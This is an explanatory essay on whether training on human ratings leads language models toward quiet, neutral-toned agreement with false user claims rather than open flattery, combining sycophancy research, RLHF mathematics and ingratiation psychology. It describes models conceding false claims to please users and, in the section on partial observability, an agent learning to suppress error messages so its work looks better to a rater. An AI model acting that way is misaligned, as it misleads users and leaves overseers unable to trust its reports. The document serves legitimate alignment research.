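# Does training on human ratings favour quiet agreement over open flattery?

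## What are the two styles of agreement, and how do ratings shape a model?

In research on language models, sycophancy means agreeing with a user, or praising them, when the facts or the quality of their work do not warrant it. A chatbot is sycophantic if it confirms a wrong date because the user sounds sure of it, or calls a weak poem a masterpiece. Dictionaries define the word as insincere praise of the powerful for the flatterer's own gain, and some early writing on AI safety also included a motive. In a 2021 account by Ajeya Cotra, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) uses as one starting point, a sycophant aims only to please you for the moment, or to meet the letter of a request, and ignores what follows later. Most researchers have since dropped the motive. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and treats sycophancy as a pattern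 in what models output, since experimenters can seldom observe an intention behind it.

Specialists mostly blame the way developers train these systems. Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 researchers, and 88.7% agreed that the primary cause is learning from human preferences. In this stage of training, people compare a model's replies and the model shifts towards the kind they pick. In the best-known case, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, in April 2025 because the model had become "overly flattering or agreeable". Those are two separate faults, and a model can have one without the other.

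An open compliment is easy to spot, but a flat "yes" to a false claim can pass for a straight answer. If raters penalize the compliment but not the "yes", training on their ratings would make models less gushing but no more truthful, and users might trust them more as a result. Whether ratings work this way is an empirical question, and discussing it first requires defining some terms.

### Stance and demeanour

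Sun and Wang's *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) is an experiment on how users come to trust a chatbot. It splits sycophancy into stance (what the model says about the user's view) and demeanour (how the model says it). In their terms, a complimentary demeanour combines explicit praise and validation with a warm, conversational register, while a neutral one omits the praise and uses a formal, informational register.

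*Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction from older research on human communication, which defines flattery as overt and excessive praise. Ingratiation is the broader practice of making oneself attractive to people with power. It can be much subtler than flattery, and may involve only agreement. Praise and agreement also seem to be separable inside language models. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) could increase or decrease praise while leaving agreement nearly unchanged.

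Suppose a user is preparing a talk about a parish church. They write that its medieval windows are thicker at the bottom because glass is a liquid and has flowed down over the centuries, and they ask whether that is right. Many people believe this, but it is false. Glass at room temperature is a solid for every practical purpose, and the panes have been uneven since they were made. Combining the two stances with the two demeanours gives four possible replies.

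| | Neutral demeanour | Complimentary demeanour |
|---|---|---|
| **Corrects the claim** | *Plain correction.* "The cause is different. Glass at room temperature is a solid, and it does not flow measurably even over centuries. Medieval glassmakers produced uneven sheets, and glaziers often set the thicker edge at the bottom." | *Correction with praise.* "What a brilliant question! You clearly have a scientist's eye. The cause is different, though. Glass at room temperature is a solid, and it does not flow measurably even over centuries. Medieval glassmakers produced uneven sheets, and glaziers often set the thicker edge at the bottom." |
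| **Concedes the claim** | *Neutral-toned concession.* "Yes. Glass has no crystal structure and behaves as a very slow liquid. Over several centuries it flows downwards under its own weight, which leaves the panes thicker at the bottom." | *Concession with praise.* "What a brilliant question! You clearly have a scientist's eye. Yes. Glass has no crystal structure and behaves as a very slow liquid. Over several centuries it flows downwards under its own weight, which leaves the panes thicker at the bottom." |

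Both replies on the right contain overt flattery, which is open, unwarranted praise, whether or not the reply agrees on the point at issue. The neutral-toned concession accepts the mistake without any praise.

Researchers do not agree on which of these replies are sycophantic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, define sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the user's message signals. Their measure is an agreement indicator, which equals 1 for both concessions and 0 for both corrections. Tone does not enter into it. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, measure something close to the reverse. They score the praise in a reply, estimate how much praise the occasion warrants, and count only the excess:

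$$\text{excess praise} = \max(0,\ \text{observed praise} - \text{warranted praise})$$

Warranted praise rises with the quality of what the user said, relative to what one would expect from that user. A ten-year-old who had puzzled over the windows might deserve the line about a scientist's eye, whereas an adult repeating a common myth does not. So one measure sorts the four replies by row and the other by column, and a result obtained with either says little about the other. (The column is not perfectly clean. In this scheme even "That's correct" registers as praise, of the faintest grade.)

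The correction with praise is harder to classify. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes three necessary conditions for sycophancy. The user must give a cue, such as a belief or a self-image; the reply must shift towards that cue; and the shift must damage "epistemic integrity", for example by dropping a correction or leaving a premise unexamined. Both concessions meet all three conditions. The correction with praise probably fails the third, because the user still learns the truth about glass. It is still sycophantic under the broader definition used at the start of this section, since the praise is unwarranted, but the harm is clearly of a different kind.

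"Quiet" can also mean implicit, as well as plain in tone. Ye and colleagues separate explicit from implicit sycophancy. The neutral-toned concession above is explicit because it opens with "Yes". An implicit version would draft a sentence for the talk that included the downward flow, without commenting on the physics. The researchers they surveyed rated these two kinds of deference to a user's position similarly. On a scale from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic), explicit deference averaged 1.13 and implicit deference 1.20. Behaviour directed at the user as a person averaged 1.15 when explicit, as with open flattery, but only 0.14 when implicit, as with a deferential tone. Because the researchers rated descriptions that spelled the behaviour out, their answers show what they would call sycophancy but not whether they would notice it in a transcript.

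The literature has not covered these forms evenly. By the same review's count, 44 of the 70 papers deal with explicit agreement on checkable claims, 12 with open praise of the user's traits or work, and 11 with replies that silently pass over a checkable error. (A paper could fall into more than one group.)

A model may repeat the myth that glass flows because its training text was full of it, and would then give any user the same answer. A study of flattery doesn't need to check for such mistakes, but a study of neutral-toned concession can easily count them as concessions unless it filters them out. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore first asked the model each question with no opinion attached, and kept only the items it answered correctly. Shapira and colleagues likewise exclude errors that arise without any signal of the user's belief.

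### A plain tone is not a disguise

Whether a neutral-toned concession is covert depends on whether the reader notices the error. A conservator of stained glass would see it at once, despite the neutral tone. A rater who knows no physics and has forty more comparisons to do that afternoon might well take the same reply for a competent answer. Calling a dry concession "covert sycophancy" because of its tone assumes that raters miss the error, which a study of raters has to establish.

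The styles do differ in what a reader needs to spot them. Anyone can see "What a brilliant question!", but noticing the concession takes knowledge of glass or the time to look it up. The suspicion that ratings favour the quiet style comes from this difference, which is real but smaller than it first appears.

People can spot praise more easily than they can judge whether it is excessive. Vennemeyer and colleagues asked two American schoolteachers, each with more than 30 years in the classroom, to mark replies that praised too much. The teachers' agreement with each other was 0.58 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and their agreement with the researchers' labels averaged 0.45. People who recognise flattery also do not necessarily punish it. Du and colleagues cite experiments in which flattery from a computer improved people's mood and raised their evaluations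 even when they knew it was insincere.

### How a rating becomes a habit

Human ratings shape a model mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes RLHF as one part of a longer sequence called post-training. Instruction tuning comes first and turns a model that only continues text into one that answers questions. Another part, reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, uses tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. RLHF belongs to the preference stage, which Lambert describes as largely about style and preferences that are hard to quantify, so it is the natural place to look for the origin of a model's tone.

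A developer first samples two or more replies from the model to the same prompt, such as the message about the church windows. Generation involves some randomness, so one reply may correct the user while another concedes. The range of replies depends on the starting model, and if it never concedes about glass, raters have no concession to choose.

A rater then reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. Raters may be paid annotators, users, experts or other language models. The two replies and the record of which one the rater chose form a preference pair. The standard form of this data does not include the rater's reason, so a rater who chose the neutral-toned concession because it seemed true leaves the same entry as one who saw the error but liked the brevity.

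Next, the developer fits a reward model to thousands of these pairs. This is a second model, which gives any reply a numerical score that predicts raters' choices. The usual form is the Bradley–Terry model, which Shapira and colleagues write in this way:

$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* and *y′* are the replies, and *r* is the score. The predicted choice depends only on the difference in scores, so two replies with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. If raters prefer the neutral-toned concession to the plain correction 60 times in 100, a reward model that matches them must score the concession higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. At 75 times in 100, the difference is about 1.10. Once fitted, the reward model also scores replies that no person has read, on subjects that no rater has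 seen, so a pattern in the rated pairs can spread to them. Shapira and colleagues worry that the reward model learns a rule of thumb that agreement is good and applies it to false premises everywhere.

Last comes optimization. The "policy" is the language model itself, regarded as a rule for producing replies, and the developer adjusts it to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

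The first term is the average score of the policy's replies. The second penalizes drift from the starting model, π_base, measured by the KL divergence between the two models' distributions of replies. The number β sets the optimization pressure. A larger β weakens the penalty, so training pushes harder towards high-scoring replies. Shapira and colleagues derive conditions under which a modest preference in the ratings can become a much stronger tendency in the model's behaviour.

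Developers use several variants. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a batch of replies to one prompt and makes each more or less likely according to how its score compares with the batch average. Best-of-N samples N replies and returns the one with the highest score without changing the model's weights, so N plays the role of β. All three inherit any bias in the judgments or scores they use.

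### Four hypotheses

The church windows make it possible to say exactly what each rival account predicts.

1. Ratings favour quiet concession. The neutral-toned concession beats the plain correction, and it also beats the concession with praise, because raters mark down the gushing and miss the error.
2. Ratings favour flattery. Praise lifts a reply whichever stance it accompanies, so the correction with praise beats the plain correction, and the concession with praise beats the neutral-toned one.
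3. Ratings favour agreement in either tone. Both concessions beat both corrections, and the compliment makes little difference.
4. The result depends on the raters and the claim. The conservator prefers a correction, the hurried layperson prefers a concession, and the ranking changes again for a claim that everyone can check.

These rival accounts can overlap. Agreement and praise might each raise a reply's score. If so, the concession with praise would score highest, and the second and third accounts would both be partly right. The fourth is hard to refute unless its defender names in advance the factor that is supposed to matter. The obvious candidate is whether the rater can tell that the claim is false. Training also need not favour sycophancy at all, because raters who reliably picked the plain correction would train it out of the model.

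The most important comparison is between the two kinds of concession, quiet and effusive. A study that compares truthful replies with sycophantic ones without recording tone can show that agreement earns higher ratings, but not whether quiet agreement is rated higher than effusive agreement. It therefore provides no evidence for or against the first and third hypotheses.

The AI-safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt informally raised the idea behind quiet concession in a comment on Nina Rimsky's 2023 AI Alignment Forum post, *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*. Later work on the technique, including *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), still cites the post. Rimsky had made Meta's Llama 2 chat model either more or less sycophantic by adding a fixed vector to its internal activity. Greenblatt doubted that anything so elaborate was necessary,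 and guessed that most of the sycophancy in that kind of test would disappear if developers told labellers to avoid it, showed them a few good and bad examples, and trained on prompts likely to provoke it. The test questions were blatant (in one, a user professes a belief in healing crystals and asks whether the model shares it), and ordinary people could surely see what was wrong with a sycophantic answer. Greenblatt added that the argument did not necessarily apply to subtle cases, which the dataset did not really contain.

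Greenblatt was describing what labellers could remove once someone had told them to look for it, which does not establish the first hypothesis. Labellers can miss a behaviour without rewarding it. The hypothesis also requires that raters who overlook a concession prefer it to the correction beside it, and they might not. Someone who cannot tell which account of the windows is right may choose by length, or by how confident each reply sounds, and those preferences could favour either the concession or the correction.

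In the same comment, Greenblatt also thought it reasonably likely that RLHF increases sycophancy indirectly, perhaps because the reward model learns to recognise a normal assistant's reply, and normal assistants on the internet tend to be agreeable. If so, sycophancy could rise in training even if raters had never favoured it, and their choices alone would not explain the increase.

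## Under what conditions would training favour quiet concession?

Greenblatt's guess concerned how a reward model might come to favour agreeable replies. Once it does, for whatever reason, the effect of optimization is a matter of calculation. Shapira and colleagues write out the exact solution to the training objective for one prompt:

$$\pi^{\star}_{\beta}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

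*Z* is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the starting model's replies, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. In this idealized account, training only changes how often the model gives each reply it could already give, and a reply's weight grows exponentially with its score.

The odds between any two replies change in a simple way, because *Z* cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^{\star}_{\beta}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\star}_{\beta}(y'\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y'\mid x)}\;e^{\beta\,(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}$$

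In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that a rater picks *y* over *y′* equal *e* raised to the difference in their scores. Training therefore multiplies the starting ratio of the two replies' probabilities by those odds raised to the power β, the training pressure. Suppose raters prefer the neutral-toned concession about the church windows to the plain correction 60 times in 100, which gives odds of 1.5. The probability of the concession relative to the correction then grows by a factor of 1.5 at a pressure of 1, about 7.6 at 5, and about 58 at 10.

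GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) use the same ratio in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They discuss drift penalties as weak as 0.001, which is a pressure of 1,000 in the notation used here. At that setting, a preference of 50.25 to 49.75 would multiply the ratio by about 22,000, though a training run that stops early would produce only part of that change. They also point out that two replies with equal scores keep the ratio they had before training, however strong the pressure. If a trained model's concessions are mostly quiet, they may have been mostly quiet before training, and the only way to find out is to examine the starting model.

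### When concession becomes more common

To get from single replies to kinds of behaviour, Shapira and colleagues take any bounded measure *g* of a reply, such as 1 if it concedes and 0 if it corrects. Their first theorem gives the change in the average of *g*:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{\star}_{\beta}}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\big(g,\;e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

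Training makes a behaviour more common if the starting model's replies that show it tend to have large weights, and rarer if they tend to have small ones. This result does not imply that RLHF inherently favours sycophancy. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, likewise interprets it as showing that the direction of the change depends on the bias in the comparison data.

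For a yes-or-no behaviour such as conceding, the right-hand side becomes

$$\frac{p_1\,p_0\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the shares of conceding and correcting replies before training, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are their average weights. The product $p_1p_0$ is tiny for a model that almost never concedes, so there is little to amplify. If a model concedes 1% of the time and its average concession weighs four times as much as its average correction, training brings the rate to only about 4%.

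Under weak pressure, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1+\beta r$, and the average weights depend only on the average scores. Concession then spreads if the reward gap is positive, that is, if conceding replies score higher on average than correcting ones. To trace this gap back to the raters, Shapira and colleagues define a mixed-pair bias statistic. Take every pairing of a conceding reply $y_1$ with a correcting reply $y_0$, find the probability that a rater prefers the concession, convert it to log-odds, and average:

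$$B(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y_1}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\left[\ln\frac{P_x(y_1\succ y_0)}{1-P_x(y_1\succ y_0)}\right]$$

If Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce the raters' choices exactly, each log-odds is the difference between two scores, and *B* equals the reward gap. The statistic belongs to a particular prompt. Raters who side with whoever is asking will produce a positive value for users on both sides of an argument, so a developer cannot cancel the bias by collecting prompts from both sides. (Shapira and colleagues conjecture that it is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies.)

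Because *B* averages log-odds, concession can win most of its comparisons with correction and still have the lower average score. Suppose nine conceding replies in ten beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth, perhaps an especially gushing one, beats it 1% of the time. Concession then wins 54% of the comparisons. But the log-odds are +0.41 for the common replies and −4.60 for the rare one, so the average is −0.09, and under weak pressure the model concedes slightly less.

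A reply is strongly disliked in this sense when nearly every rater rejects it. A few raters with intense feelings do not have the same effect, because a comparison does not record intensity. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey that shares two authors with the sycophancy paper, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) stress that one comparison from each rater cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between fiercely opposed camps. If nine raters in ten mildly enjoy a compliment and the tenth cannot stand it, the compliment wins 90% of the time and its score goes up.

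Under stronger pressure, a very bad reply has a weight close to zero. Weights cannot be negative, so a disastrous reply lowers the average weight little more than a poor one does. In the example just given, training reduces concession only while the pressure is below about 0.1. Above that, the mild preference for concession has the larger effect. At a pressure of 1, the rejected tenth has almost no weight, each of the other nine-tenths has 1.5 times the weight of a correction, and training raises the model's rate of concession from 40% to 47%.

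High scores, by contrast, can let a few exceptional replies determine the outcome. Shapira and colleagues show this with a case in which every concession scores 1, most corrections score 0, and a few corrections score much higher. Suppose one correction in twenty scores 2 and the model starts out evenly split between conceding and correcting. Concession rises to 67% at a pressure of 1 but falls to 12% at a pressure of 5, because the rare excellent corrections come to dominate. It drops below 50% at a pressure of about 2.9. A few unusually convincing concessions among many clumsy ones could dominate in the same way. A study that measures only the average reward gap can therefore help predict the effect of gentle training, but it may get even the direction wrong for hard training.

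### Separating tone from agreement

The theorem of Shapira and colleagues covers any bounded measure, so it also applies to each of the four replies about the windows. The derivation below extends their result and does not appear in their paper.

Let $p_k$ be the share of replies of type *k* before training, and let $M_k$ be the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over replies of that type. The share after training is

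$$q_k=\frac{p_k M_k}{\sum_j p_j M_j}$$

Write *N* for the neutral-toned concession and *F* for the concession with praise. Dividing one share by the other gives

$$\frac{q_N}{q_F}=\frac{p_N}{p_F}\times\frac{M_N}{M_F}$$

Quiet concession becomes more common relative to flattering concession whenever $M_N$ is larger than $M_F$, regardless of how corrections are scored. Those scores do affect the total amount of concession, which grows only if the average weight of all concessions, quiet and flattering together, exceeds the average weight of all corrections. Quiet concession can therefore gain on flattering concession while losing ground to corrections, or gain on corrections more slowly than flattering concession does. Raising or lowering both concession scores by the same amount changes how often the model concedes but not the share of concessions that are quiet. The penalty on agreement that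 Shapira and colleagues propose would have this effect.

An invented example illustrates the separation. Before training, the model gives the plain correction 40% of the time and each of the other three replies 20% of the time. The reward model scores the plain correction 0, the correction with praise 0.2, the neutral-toned concession 0.1 and the concession with praise −0.2. These scores reflect mild preferences, with raters picking the neutral-toned concession over the plain correction 52.5% of the time and over the concession with praise 57% of the time.

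At a pressure of 5, the four weights are 1, 2.718, 1.649 and 0.368. Multiplying each by its starting share gives 0.400, 0.544, 0.330 and 0.074, which add up to 1.347. Dividing each product by that total gives the second row of the table. Only the concession scores change in the next two rows. In one, raters miss more of the errors, so both concession scores rise by 0.225. In the other, raters no longer penalize gushing agreement, and a compliment adds 0.2 to a concession's score, as it does to a correction's.

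| | Scores, in column order | Plain correction | Correction with praise | Neutral-toned concession | Concession with praise | All concessions | Neutral share of concessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| Raters penalize gushing agreement | 0, 0.2, 0.1, −0.2 | 29.7% | 40.4% | 24.5% | 5.5% | 29.9% | 82% |
| They also miss more errors | 0, 0.2, 0.325, 0.025 | 18.3% | 24.9% | 46.5% | 10.4% | 56.8% | 82% |
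| No penalty on gushing agreement | 0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 | 18.4% | 25.1% | 15.2% | 41.3% | 56.5% | 27% |

(Rounding leaves some sums off by 0.1.)

When raters penalize gushing agreement, the share of concessions that are neutral in tone rises from 50% to 82%, but the model concedes less often overall. Most of the shift is towards replies that correct the user while praising them. The share of replies containing a compliment therefore rises from 40% to about 46%, and an auditor would report more sycophancy by counting compliments but less by counting false agreement.

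The same row also satisfies both comparisons in the quiet-concession hypothesis, since the neutral-toned concession outscores both the plain correction and the concession with praise. Concession still becomes less common, because a friendly correction outscores all three. Someone who tested only those two comparisons, without including friendly corrections, could confirm the hypothesis and then wrongly predict that training would make the model less truthful.

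The last two rows have almost the same total, about 57%, but 82% of the concessions are quiet in one and 73% are effusive in the other.

More pressure strengthens the pattern. With the scores in the second row and the pressure raised to 20, quiet replies make up 99.8% of concessions but only 11.5% of all replies, while corrections with praise make up 85%. Best-of-N selection behaves similarly, but Shapira and colleagues show that it depends only on the ranking of the replies, so a reward gap of a thousandth has the same effect as a gap of ten. With the ranking in the second row, keeping the best of four samples yields the correction with praise 59% of the time, the neutral-toned concession 28%, the plain correction 13% and the concession with praise 0.2%.

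The example gives every reply of one type the same score, but real reward models score such replies differently. If the scores within a type roughly follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation *s*, the average weight is $e^{\beta\mu+\beta^2s^2/2}$. At a pressure of 5, a standard deviation of 0.3 raises the average weight as much as adding 0.225 to the mean. If only the concessions vary, this is exactly the step from the second row to the third. Neutral-toned concessions might therefore become more common because their quality is uneven and some are very persuasive, even if raters think no better of the average one.

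Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study the effect of extreme scores more generally in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They treat the reward as true usefulness plus an error. If extreme errors are rare enough and independent of usefulness, relaxing the drift penalty leads to ever more useful output. If extreme errors are common, a model can reach an arbitrarily high reward with no gain in usefulness. They scored 16,000 passages from a Llama chat model with one open reward model, and the scores looked roughly normal, the safer case. But they doubt that independence holds in practice, and for sycophancy it plainly does not. A rater who misses the mistake about glass overrates the concession but not the correction, so the error in the reward depends on whether the reply is false.

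### Raters who disagree with one another

The analysis so far has treated the raters as one group with a single set of preference probabilities. Halpern and colleagues use social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into a decision, to examine what happens when raters have different tastes but the reward model must give each reply one score. With unlimited data, and a reward model that can score each reply independently, Bradley–Terry training ranks replies by their Borda score, which is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers the reply to a randomly chosen rival. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) has the same result for raters who differ in ways not captured in the reward model's input.

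The Borda rule tends to prefer a reply that nobody much minds to one that divides people, and its critics complain that it rewards blandness. Quiet concession can therefore win even if only a minority of raters dislike flattery. Imagine 100 raters who all overlook the error about glass. Fifty-five enjoy compliments and rank the replies, from best to worst: concession with praise, neutral-toned concession, correction with praise, plain correction. The other 45 can't bear flattery from a reply that agrees with them, and they rank the replies: neutral-toned concession, plain correction, correction with praise, concession with praise.

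Most raters prefer the flattering concession when they compare it directly with the neutral-toned one. Across comparisons with all of the other three responses, however, the flattering concession wins 55% of the time on average and the neutral-toned one wins 82%, because every rater prefers the neutral-toned concession to both corrections. The reward model therefore gives the neutral-toned concession the higher score, and training favours it. A researcher who only asked people which concession they preferred would have predicted the opposite.

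The way a developer handles the data can reverse this result. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent training pipelines reduce the ratings for each pair of replies to the majority's choice before fitting the reward. Replies then rank by how many of these comparisons they win. The concession with praise wins all three of its comparisons and the neutral-toned concession wins two, so the same 100 raters' judgments now train the model to flatter.

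The result also depends on which replies are sampled. Bradley–Terry training is sensitive to near-duplicates, and a language model can easily produce dozens of paraphrases of one answer. If nine in ten of the sampled replies were variants of the concession with praise, and raters were indifferent between those variants, the neutral-toned concession would mostly be compared with the one kind of reply it loses to. Its Borda score would drop below the flatterer's, even though no rater's preferences had changed.

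No set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce the choices of these 100 raters, and that weakens the link between the mixed-pair statistic and the reward gap. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four replies in which *B* is about 0.32, favouring agreement, while the fitted reward has a gap of about −0.07, favouring correction. They also prove that a sufficiently large bias survives the misfit. If every probability lies between δ and 1 − δ, and the reward model's predictions for mixed pairs are off by ε on average, then

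$$\text{reward gap}\;\ge\;B(x)-\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

If the probabilities are between 0.2 and 0.8 and the average error is two percentage points, any *B* above 0.125 guarantees a positive gap. Raters who chose the concession about 53% of the time in every mixed pair would reach that level, so the guarantee is useful even for modest biases.

Real reward models also score all replies with one shared set of parameters, so fitting one comparison well can worsen the fit to another. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that even a simple model of this kind can put two replies in the wrong order when every rater agrees on the right one. This is an existence proof, so it doesn't establish how often the error occurs with sycophancy. But it does show that Greenblatt's suspicion is coherent, because a reward model can favour a concession that no rater preferred.

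### What raters would have to notice

The usual argument that training would favour quiet concession is that raters miss the error in it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse training on ratings from people who see only part of what the model did. In one example, an AI agent installs software and can suppress error messages, while the rater reads only the log. If the rater is not suspicious enough when the log doesn't mention a component, the agent learns to hide failed installations. Under their assumptions, training maximizes how good the work looks to the rater. When this doesn't produce the best behaviour, the model must either appear better than it is or sacrifice quality for appearances. They observe that a rater who sees everything but does not fully understand it may also miss a falsehood, as could happen when a layperson reads about glass.

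This explains how a false reply can earn a good score. It does not explain why the quiet version should earn a better one than the gushing version, because the two contain the same falsehood. A crude additive model, again not taken from any of these papers, helps to show what else is necessary. Set the plain correction's score to 0. Let *a* be the appeal of a reply that agrees with the user, *h* the lift that a compliment gives, and *k* the cost of an error that the rater notices. Let $d_N$ and $d_F$ be the chances of noticing the error in the neutral-toned concession and in the concession with praise. Then

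$$r_N=a-k\,d_N,\qquad r_F=a+h-k\,d_F$$

The neutral-toned concession outscores the plain correction if *a* is greater than $k\,d_N$, which depends on how often raters catch the error in a neutral tone. It outscores the flattering concession if $k(d_F-d_N)$ is greater than *h*, which depends on how much more often they catch the error in a flattering tone, rather than on their overall vigilance. If raters miss the error equally often in both tones, quiet concession has no advantage over flattery, and raters who enjoy compliments even slightly favour the flattering concession.

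The invented scores in the table fit this model with *a* = 0.4, *h* = 0.2 and *k* = 1. In the second row, raters must catch the error 30% of the time when the tone is neutral and 80% of the time when the reply opens with "What a brilliant question!" The corresponding figures are 7.5% and 57.5% in the third row, and 30% for both tones in the last. Quiet concession wins in this way only if the compliment makes raters much more likely to catch the error.

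Raters could also dislike compliments, which would make *h* negative. Training could then favour quiet concession even if raters noticed errors equally often in both tones. Suppose a compliment lowers the rating by 0.3 whether the reply concedes or corrects, and raters catch the error 30% of the time in both tones. After training at a pressure of 5, 82% of concessions are again quiet, but the plain correction is now the most common reply, at 47%, followed by the neutral-toned concession at 39%. Comparing ratings of the two kinds of correction would distinguish these explanations. A general distaste for flattery would lower the rating of a correction that comes with praise, whereas a compliment that only makes raters more alert to errors would not, since a correct answer contains no error to find.

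## Do people notice quiet agreement as readily as praise?

Decades before anyone trained a chatbot, psychologists studied whether people who want to please their bosses do better to praise them or to agree with them. They usually concluded that agreement is safer.

### Why agreement can pass as honest

In his 1964 theory of ingratiation, the psychologist Edward E. Jones described three main tactics: flattery, self-promotion and opinion conformity, which means agreeing with people in order to be liked. *Observers' Perceptions of Ingratiation Strategies and Context* (Hamilton, 1983) quotes Jones's warning that a transparent flatterer "loses ground and suffers from the attempt", because the target responds with mistrust or hostility. A compliment can also offend by implying surprise that the other person did so well. Conformity is less risky because listeners can seldom tell what the speaker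 really thinks, and a skilled conformist disagrees now and then, mildly and on points that don't matter.

Agreement also has an innocent explanation. If a colleague says you have a date right, it's most likely because you do. But nobody needs to mention your scientist's eye to answer a question about glass. *Set up for a Fall* (2018), a paper on flattery towards corporate leaders, treats opinion conformity as an indirect form of flattery, since agreeing with people validates their judgment. Agreement may also work without appealing to vanity, because people tend to like those who seem to share their attitudes.

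Stern and Westphal (2010), in *Stealthy Footsteps to the Boardroom*, interviewed 42 directors of large American firms to find tactics that targets are less likely to recognise as ingratiation. Mays, in *Corporate Sweet Talk*, a summary from the business school where Stern then taught, reports that flattery helped executives win seats on other firms' boards only if the target did not see it as an attempt to win favour. This is evidence that hiding the motive helps, but not that agreement works better than praise, because a flatterer can also hide the motive, for instance by praising someone to a mutual friend. As Du and colleagues point out, a chatbot has no rank, no career to advance and usually no audience, so users lack the most obvious reason to suspect either its compliments or its agreement.

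Readers in Hamilton's study recognised agreement as ingratiation about as often as they recognised compliments. Twelve male students tried to make an experimenter like them, using each tactic in turn, and 79 other students read and classified nine of the conversations. Hamilton kept conversations from two speakers. Whichever tactic the speaker used, between 66 and 69 of the 79 readers classified the first speaker's conversation as ingratiating, and 53 or 54 did so for the second. Hamilton observed that theorists firmly asserted that conformity is harder to detect but had little conclusive evidence for it, and the study didn't provide any.

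Both conformists were crude, though, changing a view they had just expressed to match the experimenter's. Hamilton suggests that more moderate conformity might look like sincere agreement. In the main experiment, 350 students rated how coherent the conversations seemed, meaning how logical, organised and effective, on a scale from 7 to 49. Flattery scored lowest, at 20.1 when the student in the conversation had an obvious reason to ingratiate himself and 18.2 when he did not, compared with 22.3 and 21.7 for conformity. Readers therefore found flattery clumsier than conformity, but the scores do not measure suspicion.

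Hamilton cites a 1967 experiment by Jones and colleagues in which bystanders were more sensitive to an ingratiator's insincerity than the targets were. Annotators who rate answers to other people's prompts are bystanders, while users who press a thumbs-up button are targets. If the finding carries over to chatbots, paid annotators should catch more of both quiet agreement and open flattery than users do.

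### Varying tone and agreement separately

Sun and Wang tested the distinction between stance and demeanour in an experiment. They randomly assigned 224 American adults to talk about self-driving cars with one of four GPT-4o chatbots, for about six minutes on average. Each chatbot began with a neutral overview and asked for the participant's opinion. The adaptive versions then argued for whatever side the participant took, stressing only benefits to supporters and only risks to sceptics. The consistent versions kept giving both sides. Two of the four chatbots had instructions to be warm and use praise, and the other two to avoid praise and emotion.

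Afterwards, participants rated how much the replies felt artificial, seemed insincere, or pretended something just to please users. Reversing these ratings gives a perceived authenticity score from 1 to 7.

| | Complimentary tone | Neutral tone |
|---|---|---|
| **Adapts to the participant's view** | 3.55 | 4.09 |
| **Keeps a balanced view** | 4.03 | 3.71 |

Adapting lowered the complimentary chatbot's authenticity rating by about half a point and raised the neutral one's by slightly less. Averaged over the two tones, adapting made no significant difference (p = .81), so an experiment that ignored tone would have missed the effect. The interaction between stance and tone is statistically significant (p = .033) but small, with a partial eta squared of .02, which means it accounts for about 2% of the variation in authenticity that the other factors leave unexplained.

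The most useful comparison for the quiet-concession hypothesis is between the two adapting chatbots. The neutral one scored 0.54 points higher, a difference of about 1.9 standard errors. That is just short of the usual threshold for significance, and no other pair comes closer. The evidence therefore depends on the pattern across all four scores, which a repeat of the experiment could easily fail to reproduce. If the true interaction is as large as the one Sun and Wang observed, another sample of 224 would produce a significant result only a little more than half the time.

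The scores fit better with praise making people suspicious of agreement than with a general distaste for compliments. The balanced chatbot scored 4.03 with praise and 3.71 without, though that difference is only about 1.1 standard errors. One explanation, from Sun and Wang, is that people may accept one friendly signal without question but start looking for a motive when two come together.

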